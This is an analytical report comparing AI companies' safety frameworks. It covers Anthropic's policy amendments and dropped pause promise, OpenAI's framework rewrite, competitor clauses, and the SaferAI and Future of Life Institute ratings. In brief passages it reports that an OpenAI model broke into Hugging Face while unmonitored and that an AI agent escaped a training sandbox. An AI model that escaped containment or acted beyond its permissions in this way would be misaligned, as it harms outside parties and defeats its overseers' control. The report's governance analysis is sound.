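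### The revisions since

Anthropic amended the policy four more times in the next five months.

| Version | Main changes |
|---|---|
| 3.1, 2 April 2026 | Clarifies the threshold for automated research, changes how Anthropic uses internal feedback, and states that it may pause even when the policy doesn't require it |
| 3.2, 29 April 2026 | Lets the trust request outside review of risk reports, gives it approval over the choice of reviewers, and requires regular briefings for it |
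| 3.3, 26 May 2026 | Revises the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons, and the rules for reporting on individual models between risk reports |
| 3.4, 8 July 2026 | Revises the research threshold again, requires Anthropic to disclose each redaction, lets several reviewers divide a report between them, and guarantees the unredacted text to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance |

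Before version 3.2, Anthropic only had to consult the trust about reviewers. Now the trust can send a risk report to an outside reviewer even if management sees no need, and management can't choose a reviewer the trust rejects. But the trust generally can't stop a release because of what the reviewer finds. The policy requires the trust's approval of a risk report only when Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers already pose.

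Version 3.3 made the biological threshold stricter in one way and looser in another. The threshold now includes weapons with consequences comparable to those of COVID-19, whereas in version 3.0 it concerned weapons that could do damage "far beyond" that. But a model must now be able to replace a scarce specialist, when before it only had to give significant help to a capable team. A model that greatly sped up such a team's work without replacing its specialist might have crossed the old threshold but not the new one.

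The policy also narrowed which internal models a risk report must cover, though no changelog entry mentions this directly. Under version 3.0, a report had to cover an internal model if it posed significant extra risks under any of the policy's thresholds, including those for weapons. Under version 3.4, a report has to cover an internal model only for extra risks from misalignment or automated research. The narrower rule is defensible because most people who want help with a weapon can't reach a model that stays inside the company, but it leaves out employees who can and thieves who steal the model.

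### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Anthropic defended the rewrite partly by citing its own test results. It had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead, its tests left it in a "zone of ambiguity", where it could show neither that the biological risks were low nor that they were high. Meanwhile, the US government had shifted its attention to competitiveness and growth. Some of the hardest safeguards also looked impossible for one company to build. RAND, a research organisation, has said that the highest security level it defines for model weights is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

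Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, also thought the old policy put Anthropic's staff under pressure to find that a model hadn't crossed a threshold, because crossing one could force a pause. He argued that companies know too little about future models to choose binding commitments wisely, and might be stuck with ones that do little for safety.

Williams and Freund initially disliked the rewrite but came to support it, with reservations. They thought Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise and pause, and probably fall behind its rivals. It could keep the promise until it became inconvenient, then use an existing escape clause that let it lower its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones. Or it could drop the promise openly and explain why. They preferred the last option because they doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused.

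They also worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitments but not the new reports. They thought Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as minimum spending or staffing for its safety goals, or board approval for every model above a certain capability. These promises would have burdened the company much less than a pause, and an auditor could easily have checked the spending or staffing minimum.

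Mowshowitz agreed that admitting the change was better than quietly amending the policy just before a release, but he argued that Anthropic had broken promises that people had relied on. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, recalled Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, had rebuked a critic for doubting that the policy made clear when Anthropic would pause. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, another critic, said the promises had helped the company dismiss its critics and recruit people who cared about safety. He added that they had strengthened the case for voluntary commitments at a time when governments were more open to regulation.

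If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right, the harm is hard to reverse. An engineer who joined Anthropic in 2023 because of the promise to pause can resign, but can't take back three years of work on its models. A government that chose to wait for voluntary commitments can't easily recover the political support it had for a law.

Anthropic's staff gave mixed replies. Hubinger said he had meant that the policy was clear about where the lines were, not that they would never move. Thomas conceded more, saying that many employees, including himself, had made the commitments sound more ironclad than they were, and that this showed "pretty poor judgement". He added that no version of the policy had explained what a "commitment" meant in a document that everyone expected to change.

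Anthropic has a good defence on the wording, since the policy had always allowed amendments. The critics have the stronger case about the impression the company gave, and Thomas largely accepts it. Habryka thought the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that the company should still answer for having made the promise. That seems the fairest position. But the policy itself provided little accountability, because a company that amends a promise under its own procedure has committed no breach that anyone could punish.

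In a follow-up two days later, Mowshowitz also objected that nothing in the new policy automatically stops a release. Anthropic asks developers to make a "strong argument" for safety at certain thresholds, but in practice Anthropic decides whether its own argument is strong.

### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

OpenAI has revised its Preparedness Framework less often. Under the first version, from December 2023, it rated each model's risk after safeguards and could release only models rated "medium" or lower. The April 2025 version replaced that rating with a decision by leadership on whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI made the judgement under both versions, but outsiders could compare the ratings from one model to the next. The 2025 revision also dropped persuasion from the tracked risks.

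On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework again. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company had concluded that the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building, and outside organisations would help revise it. There was a good case for stricter rules on training, because OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face. Its chief scientist said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do.

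No new version of the framework is known as of early December 2026. OpenAI used the existing one when it rated Astra in September. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes safeguards, covering sandboxes, monitoring and incident response, but is not a new framework. OpenAI has therefore spent more than three months judging its models by a document it considers outdated.

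The delay matters even though OpenAI's practices have become stricter in the meantime. The company now requires its new monitoring for all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It can currently drop that requirement by changing an internal rule, but would have to amend the framework if the requirement were written there.

OpenAI and the press also disagree about what happened to the staff who did this work. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after the Hugging Face breach, and divided the work among existing teams. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026), which summarised that report, says the company described the change as streamlining before a stock-market listing. An OpenAI spokesperson then said, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team,"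 and added that the leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The *Financial Times* has not withdrawn its report.

In both accounts, senior staff handle each subject separately, so the dispute is partly over what counts as a team. The practical concern is whether anyone still looks at all the risks together. Constantin wrote that no single team does so now. By OpenAI's account, Jain is at least in a position to do it, but outsiders can't tell how much of her time or staff goes to it.

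### Telling adaptation from weakening

In its policy, Anthropic says it will try not to make roadmap goals less ambitious "simply because we are unable to achieve them". The same rule is a useful test for amendments to any framework.

The test is to compare what the company would have had to do with a specific model under each version. If the new text allows something the old one forbade, the company has loosened the rule, even if it calls the change a clarification. Loosening it may still have been right. The change is adaptation if the company has learnt something about the danger, or how to measure it, that shows the old rule protects poorly, but it is weakening if the danger is the same and the company has only found the rule too expensive, slow or hard to keep while rivals press ahead. A change made shortly before the rule would have applied deserves more suspicion, and the company should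 have to show that it had the new evidence before it made the change.

Anthropic loosened its ASL-3 standard by excluding sophisticated insiders from it. Its stated reason concerned how attackers would get help, which suggests it was adapting the standard to the threat. But it made the change in the same month the standard first applied, and outsiders had only the company's own account of its reasoning.

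Anthropic's removal of its promise to pause is a clearer case. If a future model crossed the automated-research threshold before Anthropic had safeguards that made the risk acceptable, version 2.2 would have required the company to pause or openly invoke its escape clause. Under version 3.4, it could usually publish its risk assessment and continue. Anthropic did learn that its thresholds were hard to measure, but that is a reason to write better thresholds. Its reasons for dropping the promise were mostly about competitors, governments and cost. By this test, the change weakened the framework. The risk reports make up for only part of that, because Anthropic can report a danger without being obliged to reduce it.

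Readers can apply the same test to OpenAI's next framework. If it would have required monitoring on the model that broke into Hugging Face, it will be stronger than the 2025 version in at least that respect. It will be weaker if it would have let OpenAI continue all its work on Astra in August without extra controls.

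## How one company's safeguards depend on its competitors

A company can lower its safeguards without amending its framework if the framework already allows this when a rival behaves badly. Clauses that allow it rely on marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to existing risk, including that from competitors' models. The argument is that if a rival's chatbot already helps people make weapons, a second chatbot that gives the same help makes the world only slightly more dangerous.

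### What the clauses allow

Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may relax its own requirements in a capability area if another developer creates or releases a model with High or Critical capability in that area "without instituting comparable safeguards". OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. The clause allows this only if the rival lacks comparable safeguards and OpenAI meets all four conditions.

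OpenAI can also take rivals into account without invoking the clause. Whenever its Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments". The framework doesn't repeat the four conditions there. OpenAI might say they apply anyway, but if the group gave some weight to a rival's model in an ordinary decision, an outsider would struggle to show that OpenAI had relaxed a requirement.

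Google DeepMind has a looser rule. In deciding whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable, it considers what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them. If those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, it judges the marginal risk of its own release "likely low". The passage does not require the company to announce that it used this argument or to stay safer than its rivals. Google DeepMind may also consider its protection against theft adequate if it matches that of similarly capable models. If two companies followed that rule, each could cite the other's poor security to justify its own.

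These rules partly undo the effect of the fixed baselines in the companies' thresholds, such as OpenAI's comparison with the tools available in 2021. A rival's release can't stop a model from crossing such a threshold, but it can reduce what the company must do once the model crosses it.

The 2025 version of Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* built a comparison into its thresholds, which depended on how far frontier AI would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If that means compared with other AI models, a new model that merely matched a rival's would enable nothing unique. The phrase "frontier AI" fits better with a comparison to tools that don't use AI, in which case a rival's model makes no difference. Meta replaced the framework in April 2026, so the test may no longer apply.

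Under an appendix to Anthropic's voluntary policy, competitors' conduct can oblige the company to do more. It mostly concerns "highly capable" models, those that cross the automated-research threshold. If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it will delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument and its own protection is worse than theirs. If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything to do so.

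Neither promise to delay applies in a close race with at least one careless competitor, which is probably when a delay would matter most. Anthropic wrote in July 2026 that no developer had yet paused for safety while others continued without strong safeguards, but that this scenario was likely enough to prepare for. It also said it would strongly consider pausing in cases the appendix doesn't cover.

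Anthropic attaches conditions to its own use of marginal risk. If it finds that the industry as a whole poses a high risk, and justifies going ahead partly by pointing to other developers, its risk report must compare its models and safeguards with theirs. The report must also explain the benefits of continuing and what Anthropic has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if its own contribution is small. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the August 2026 report's coverage of both absolute and marginal risk. Unlike OpenAI's, Anthropic's conditions don't require it to stay safer than the rival, but it separately plans to maintain or improve its existing protections against biological misuse whatever others do.

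### How safeguards could fall in turn

Suppose four developers, A to D, have equally capable models. Each year 4,000 people seek help with a weapon, 1,000 from each model, and each person tries once. Each model's safeguards stop 99 percent of its 1,000, so 40 people in total get help. D then releases a version that stops only 80 percent, and the total rises to 230. C's customers have been complaining that its model refuses harmless requests. Since D now accounts for most of the danger, C relaxes its safeguards a little, and A and B do the same.

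| Step | A stops | B stops | C stops | D stops | People who get help | Increase from previous step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before D's release | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 40 | – |
| D releases its new version | 99% | 99% | 99% | 80% | 230 | 475% |
| C relaxes | 99% | 99% | 97% | 80% | 250 | 9% |
| B relaxes | 99% | 97% | 97% | 80% | 270 | 8% |
| A relaxes | 97% | 97% | 97% | 80% | 290 | 7% |
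| C, B and A each relax again | 95% | 95% | 95% | 80% | 350 | 6–7% for each company |

Each cut by A, B or C adds 20 people, but the percentage increase is smaller each time because the total keeps growing. Together, their six cuts add 120 people, a 52 percent increase. All three companies could still truthfully announce that they were far more protective than D.

OpenAI's condition about overall risk would stop this slide if the company had to compare the combined effect of all the cuts with the starting point of 230 people who got help before C's first cut. If each company considered only its own latest cut, it might decide every time that the increase in risk was not meaningful. The framework doesn't specify which comparison to make.

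If all four developers had adopted and followed the condition that a company must stay more protective than its rival, none could have used the clause to make the first cut, because each would have needed a rival that was already less protective. But D may never have published a framework. Once D has released its model, the condition lets the others fall almost to 80 percent. Google DeepMind's rule doesn't set even that minimum.

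Rigorous confirmation would slow the slide, because C would have to test D's model itself instead of relying on rumours. C could test a model on sale, but could hardly test one that D uses only internally. A public announcement would let critics object, though it would also tell B that C had moved. The condition about staying more protective should also reverse the slide if the rival improves. If D returned to 99 percent while the others stayed at 95 percent, the models would help 160 people a year, four times as many as at the start. A, B and C would then fail the condition until they raised their safeguards again. But if D had published its model's weights, nobody could recall the model, and the others could keep citing it.

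The harm from the cuts depends on whether attackers would switch to the model with the weakest safeguards. If all 4,000 could use D's model and knew it was the weakest, 800 would get help whatever A, B and C did. In the table, people stay with the first model they try, so every cut does harm. Real attackers probably fall between these two cases, since some won't know which model is weakest and others won't be able to access it. A company that invokes marginal risk should therefore have to show that attackers would switch to the rival's model, not just that the model exists.

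For the same reason, Google DeepMind overstates the problem when it writes that certain safeguards would protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". Google DeepMind (2025) had earlier claimed, more defensibly, that one company's security measures lose much of their social value if others don't adopt them.

### Whether a company can slow down alone

Google DeepMind and Anthropic both describe safety as a collective action problem, in which each company's sensible choice leaves everyone worse off. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses the best-known example, the prisoner's dilemma. Two companies would both rather slow down together than race, but each does better by racing whatever the other does, so they race. Staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a letter in July 2026 acknowledging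 that no company could realistically slow down alone. According to Fortune (2026), the labs wanted government-backed guidance that would verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at once. Some experts suggested an international agreement like those on nuclear arms, because many people believe a pause would give China the lead.

Anthropic stopped promising to keep the absolute risk from its models acceptable regardless of what other developers did. It explains the change by arguing that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models.

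This is a serious objection to a long pause. In its appendix, Anthropic promises to delay only while it believes it has a significant lead. Suppose it builds a model that could automate its research, its nearest competitor is four months behind, and adequate safeguards will take eight months. Anthropic would delay at first, but its promise would probably lapse before the safeguards were half finished. A company that wants time for safety therefore has a reason to get further ahead, and its rivals may respond by speeding up.

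OpenAI's conduct in 2026 suggests that companies can withstand shorter pauses. In August, it slowed down without waiting for Anthropic, its main competitor, to agree. Days earlier, Anthropic had said that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary, as Axios noted in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models again in September, after an AI agent escaped a training sandbox. It later said it had done so "at a real competitive cost", Constantin reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). OpenAI hasn't said how large that cost was, but it still released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

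Racing can hurt a company too. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that even more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without the August pause. If he is right, slowing down can help a company keep the people it needs to compete, and the prisoner's dilemma exaggerates the reward for racing. But Freedman also expected market pressure to affect how long such efforts lasted, and a company that can pause for two weeks may not be able to pause for a year.

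On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI can surpass people, and show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each limit. They wrote that OpenAI would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gave up human control, and there they made no exception for what rivals do. They also argued that shared rules would keep careful companies from being left behind but, as Constantin pointed out, they did not say who would check compliance or what would happen to companies that broke the rules.

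### Whether the frameworks back one another up

Several frameworks might seem safer than one, just as several safeguards on a single model are safer than one. If a model has five independent safeguards and each fails against 10 percent of attacks, an attack succeeds only when all five fail, which happens once in 100,000 attacks (0.1⁵).

But the frameworks govern different models. Anthropic's safeguards don't cover Google DeepMind's model, so an attacker blocked by one company can try the other. Suppose each of five developers has a 90 percent chance of having adequate safeguards, again independently. The chance that all five do is 0.9 to the fifth power, or about 59 percent, which leaves a 41 percent chance that at least one does not. This is the relevant risk if a single unsafe model is enough for a catastrophe. With ten such developers, the chance that all have adequate safeguards falls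 to about 35 percent. For that chance to be 90 percent with five developers, each would need about a 98 percent chance of having adequate safeguards.

Neither set of safeguards is likely to be fully independent. Companies borrow from one another's frameworks and use similar techniques, so they will tend to succeed or fail together. That raises the chance that all five developers are adequate, to as much as 90 percent if their outcomes always match. But shared weaknesses make five safeguards on one model less effective. If one attack in 20 uses a trick that defeats all of them, at least 5 percent of attacks succeed, 5,000 times the rate calculated above.

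The competitor clauses apply only after one company has fallen short, so they don't change the 59 percent. They affect how many other companies follow, and so whether a government has to deal with one unsafe model or several.

Some harms also build up over many attacks rather than coming from a single disaster. If criminals used five models equally for ransomware and couldn't easily switch between them, good safeguards on four could prevent most of the damage.

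Companies can protect the public from one another's models in other ways. The Preparedness Framework calls on OpenAI to contribute to cyberdefence tools when a model reaches High in cybersecurity, and to pandemic preparedness when one reaches Critical in biology. A browser whose flaws have been fixed is harder to attack, whichever model the attacker uses. Victims' own defences can also help. Fortune reported that Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion by OpenAI's agents days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own testing. Rivals' frameworks would not have stopped those agents, because none of the frameworks applied to them.

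### What companies gain from having different frameworks

Different frameworks let companies try different methods and copy what works. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that its Capabilities Reports and Safeguards Reports parallel Anthropic's policy. If governments had imposed one detailed framework on every company in 2023, that framework might not have included either kind of report.

A strong safeguard at one company also shows rivals that such a safeguard is feasible. When OpenAI disclosed how much computing power its new monitoring used, competitors could less easily dismiss such monitoring as too expensive. Under Anthropic's appendix, if Anthropic's own monitoring were significantly worse and it could match OpenAI's at a similar cost, it would have to make a significant effort to do so. Anthropic would judge both points itself, but its employees could use OpenAI's figure to argue for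 the change. Companies can copy weaker rules just as easily, which GovAI's analysts feared would happen when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause.

Altman and Brockman also argue in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that competition gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. A company with the only frontier model would have no careless rivals to worry about, but its customers could not switch to another frontier model if the company became careless.

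These are good reasons to let companies exceed one another's safeguards in different ways, but they don't justify letting a company do less because a rival has done less. A shared minimum standard could prevent that and still leave companies free to experiment with stricter safeguards.

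## Scoring the frameworks against one another

Anyone who wants a shared minimum standard first needs to know how the existing frameworks differ. Outside organisations have tried listing what each framework contains, scoring how firmly it commits the company, and grading the company's conduct.

### Counting what the frameworks contain

METR lists nine elements that a framework might include. The table gives its counts for the twelve frameworks published as of December 2025.

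| Element | Frameworks with it | Companies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, NVIDIA |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 | – |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Tests that draw out a model's full ability | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA, xAI |
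| Timing or frequency of tests | 9 | Cohere, NVIDIA, xAI |
| Accountability | 12 | – |
| Plans for updating the framework | 12 | – |

The frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 include all nine elements, while Cohere's includes four. The inventory makes omissions easy to see. For example, four companies set no conditions for halting development.

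But the presence of an element is weak evidence of its strength. METR credits both Amazon and xAI with security for model weights. Amazon's description fills nearly three pages and names specific encryption standards, as Stelling and colleagues point out, while xAI wrote only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards". An inspector would know what to look for at Amazon but not at xAI. The count for accountability is even less informative because METR includes "intentions" to set up oversight, so a company that might consult outsiders gets the same credit as one that has promised an annual audit.

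### SaferAI's scores

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that researches AI risk management, tried to measure how strong each part of a framework was, as well as whether it was present. They broke the four parts of a framework into 65 criteria, adapted from practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored twelve companies on every criterion, for a total of 780 scores.

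Each score is 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 percent. A framework gets 0 if it doesn't mention a practice, 50 if it gives decent detail but leaves important gaps, and 100 if the company could hardly do better. A commitment worded "we will" scores higher than one worded "we may". The criteria carry different weights, but each of the four parts counts for a quarter of the total. One researcher scored the first three parts and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed everything.

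The scoring covered only the frameworks, not system cards or research papers. Large companies publish more of those, and a paper may describe something a company did only once.

| Company | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Treating risks | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
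| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
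| Best practice on every criterion | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

The six companies whose frameworks include all nine of METR's elements score from 18 to 34 percent here, and their governance scores range from 12 to 49.

Stelling and colleagues produced the bottom row by combining the highest scores that any company achieved on each criterion. A company that adopted all of its peers' best practices would score 54 percent, three times the median. The gap is widest in governance. Banks and airlines have long had risk officers, board committees and internal auditors, so AI companies could probably copy these arrangements now. For risk analysis, even the combined score is low, perhaps because nobody has yet developed good methods for AI.

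On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score went to a company outside the five that the study treats as leading developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI). G42, for example, was the only company with a dedicated risk committee of managers. The leading developers could learn from such examples. But a company far from the frontier may find it easier to make ambitious promises, because it faces less pressure to carry them out.

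### From a sentence to a score

One of the criteria is whether a company has described its risk tolerance in each area. The company can meet it by describing a scenario, without giving any numbers.

Google DeepMind scored 10 percent. It wrote that its thresholds correspond to a "heightened risk of severe harm" but didn't define those terms, and it wrote of its misalignment thresholds that "we do not associate them with explicit risk acceptance criteria". xAI scored 50 percent because it gave a figure for misuse (more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage) but none for loss of control. Meta scored 75 percent, the highest of the twelve. For each risk, it listed the "catastrophic outcomes we must strive to prevent", such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud and scams.

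Meta's score of 75 percent seems generous, because its list shows which harms it wants to prevent but not how likely it would let them become. Two further criteria require probabilities, and Meta scored 10 and 0 percent on them. The three criteria count equally, so Meta averages 28 percent for defining its risk tolerance, which is still the best result.

The first of these criteria makes up only about 2.3 percent of the total score, but that is enough to affect the ranking. Meta finished roughly three-quarters of a point ahead of Google DeepMind. If the scorers had rated Meta one step lower on this criterion, at 50, and Google DeepMind one step higher, at 25, Meta would have lost about 0.6 points overall and Google DeepMind would have gained about 0.35. Google DeepMind would then probably have finished ahead.

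### What the companies leave out

No company expressed its risk tolerance as a combination of severity and probability. OpenAI came closer than most by quantifying severe harm, but it didn't say what probability of harm on that scale would make it stop. No company set a measurable target for its safeguards against misuse either, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1 percent. Without such figures, outsiders can't tell whether a company's safeguards are as strong as it intended.

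The companies did even worse on dangers that nobody has listed yet. Nine scored 0 on commitments to look for unknown risks before deployment, and Amazon, G42 and NVIDIA scored 10 or less. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework had promised a "dedicated workstream" for adding new categories of risk, but the version that replaced it scored 0. A company could therefore follow its framework and still miss a serious danger that the framework doesn't list.

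Companies use discretionary wording most often where a firm promise would be most burdensome. No company scored above 50 percent for committing to stop when its safeguards fall short. xAI was one of four that scored 50 percent, although it wrote only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable". Commitments to halt either deployment or development count toward this score, which may explain why xAI did well even though METR found no conditions for halting development in xAI's framework.

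Independent oversight was also rare. Only Anthropic clearly had an executive dedicated to risk, and it was unclear whether that person's job was to challenge decisions or to make them. Seven companies scored 0 on internal audit. Only OpenAI and Naver described a board committee with a clear role in safety decisions. All twelve companies scored 0 on whether they promised to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference. Without that promise, a company can invite evaluators in and still try to soften what they publish.

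Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks work better as tools for companies' own learning than for outside accountability. Companies still working out how to test their models benefit from being able to change their methods, but outsiders need commitments to stay fixed long enough to check them. They don't settle which purpose the frameworks should serve, but California and the EU already use them for accountability, so wording that suits experimentation must now also work as a legal commitment.

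### Grading conduct as well

The *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades companies on what they do as well as what they promise. The summer edition covers nine companies, using public material and a 35-question survey, with evidence collected up to 3 June. Its 37 indicators are grouped into six domains. Safety frameworks are one domain, and the others include risk assessment, current harms and information sharing.

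Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, gave letter grades in the domains they knew. They could weigh the indicators within a domain as they saw fit. The institute averaged their grades for each domain, then averaged the domain grades.

| Company | Stelling and colleagues, overall score | Future of Life Institute, frameworks | Future of Life Institute, overall |
|---|---|---|---|
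| Anthropic | 34% | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C |
| Meta | 21% | C- | D+ |
| xAI | 16% | D | F |
| Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) | No framework | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | No framework | D- | D- |
| DeepSeek | No framework | F | F |
| Mistral AI | No framework | F | F |

The letter grades are not exact. The institute gives OpenAI an overall C in its table and a C+ in its text, for the same numerical score of 2.28.

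The reviewers judged Anthropic's framework the most detailed. But one of them wrote that Anthropic's retreat from its promise to pause had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and the institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided similar pledges. It also criticised all the published frameworks for rarely using numerical thresholds and for giving independent overseers little power. It recommended that OpenAI remove its leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group. Meta's framework doesn't give the board a say over deployment, and xAI's has no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a release decision.

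Conduct makes the most difference for xAI, which fell from a D for its framework to an F overall, partly because of reports that people had used its Grok models to make sexual images of minors. The frameworks grade also reflects more than documents. Z.ai and Alibaba have no framework but scored only one step below xAI on it, because the reviewers gave them credit for having dedicated safety teams.

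Both ratings put Anthropic and OpenAI at the top, but they are not fully independent, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. The institute took its indicators for frameworks and much of the underlying evidence from SaferAI, and its own reviewers did only the grading. If SaferAI's criteria omit something important, both ratings may omit it too.

### How far to trust the scores

Stelling and colleagues concede that scoring involves judgement and that reasonable people could disagree about a passage. OpenAI's 0 for unknown risks is an example. The Future of Life Institute, reviewing the same version of the Preparedness Framework, noted that OpenAI uses red-teaming and bug bounties to find unknown vulnerabilities. The 0 is defensible, because a new way to break into a system is different from a new kind of catastrophe, but another scorer might have given 10 or 25. The SaferAI team kept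 reviewing its scores until few disagreements remained, so the final figures don't show how far apart independent scorers would have been.

Small differences between companies therefore mean little. Six companies, from Meta down to NVIDIA, scored between 16 and 21 percent, and changing a few judgements could reorder them. The finding that every company scored low is more robust, because none reached 50 percent in any of the four parts, and weighting the parts differently would not bring any overall score to 50 percent.

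Averaging can also hide the change that matters most. The criterion on pausing counts for 3.25 percent of the total. If Anthropic's score on it had dropped from 50 to 0 when the company abandoned its promise to pause, its overall score would have fallen by less than two points. Anthropic could have made up the loss by promising a first-rate internal audit, a criterion on which it had scored only 25. Readers who care about one commitment will learn more from its individual score than from the total.

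The paper also concedes that its benchmark is "aspirational". Aviation and nuclear power developed their practices over decades, partly by learning from accidents, and AI companies have no comparable record from which to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. A company could improve its score by publishing a probability it had more or less invented, without making anyone safer. The 54 percent ceiling is a fairer comparison, because at least one company has already written down each practice it counts. But it doesn't show that a single company could carry out all of them, or that what works for Naver would work for OpenAI.

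The study discloses that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third. Without G42, the median would still be 18 percent and the ceiling would fall only to about 52 percent.

A more serious limit, which the authors also accept, is that they scored only what companies wrote. A company may do more or less than it writes down. xAI, for instance, had promised to share its evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a system card. The scores also reflect whether a framework describes a practice, not whether the practice is good. A company can earn a high score for a precisely defined threshold even if the threshold is so high that a dangerous model would fall below it. Grading companies' conduct helps only partly. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't independently verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are truthful.

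Companies also revise their frameworks faster than researchers update the ratings. Stelling and colleagues note that they scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, not the 2026 rewrite. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI have since replaced their frameworks too. Some of the study's summaries were out of date even while it was under way. In one, the researchers praise Google DeepMind for naming several safety councils, though the company had removed those names from the version they scored.

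The Future of Life Institute used newer texts for Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, but its reviewers received xAI's August 2025 framework, which xAI had replaced five months before the deadline for evidence. They also received both of Anthropic's frameworks but only OpenAI's voluntary one, although OpenAI had published its compliance framework six days before the deadline. This may explain some of the difference between Anthropic's and OpenAI's grades.

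The most dependable findings are those that identify omissions, such as the finding that no risk tolerance includes a probability. Anyone can check these against the text without deciding whether a vague paragraph deserves 25 percent or 50. Omissions are also the easiest flaws for a company to fix, so a rating that names them gives the company's safety staff something specific to ask for.

But neither organisation can make a company respond. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI didn't answer the Future of Life Institute's survey, though xAI had answered earlier ones. The institute could record that they hadn't replied and grade them on public information. A bad grade may embarrass a company or put off a job applicant, but the company's executives don't have to explain it to anyone.

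## Converting different thresholds into a common minimum

A score can show that one framework is more detailed than another, but not whether a model that crosses OpenAI's threshold would also cross Google DeepMind's. To make that comparison possible, Anterola and colleagues proposed in July 2026 a common minimum, which they call a floor, and a shared procedure for measuring whether a model has reached it. Each company could still set a stricter threshold. Outsiders could start measuring now, and a regulator could enforce the floor later if a government gave it the power to inspect and punish.

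### The formula for misuse

For cyberattacks and biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues convert each threshold into expected harm. They calculate it separately for each kind of attack:

*expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success*

The harm that AI adds is the expected harm with AI minus the expected harm without it, summed over all kinds of attack. The result is then multiplied by a factor for the type of release, which is 1 for ordinary public access, higher for publishing the weights, and lower for restricting the model to vetted customers.

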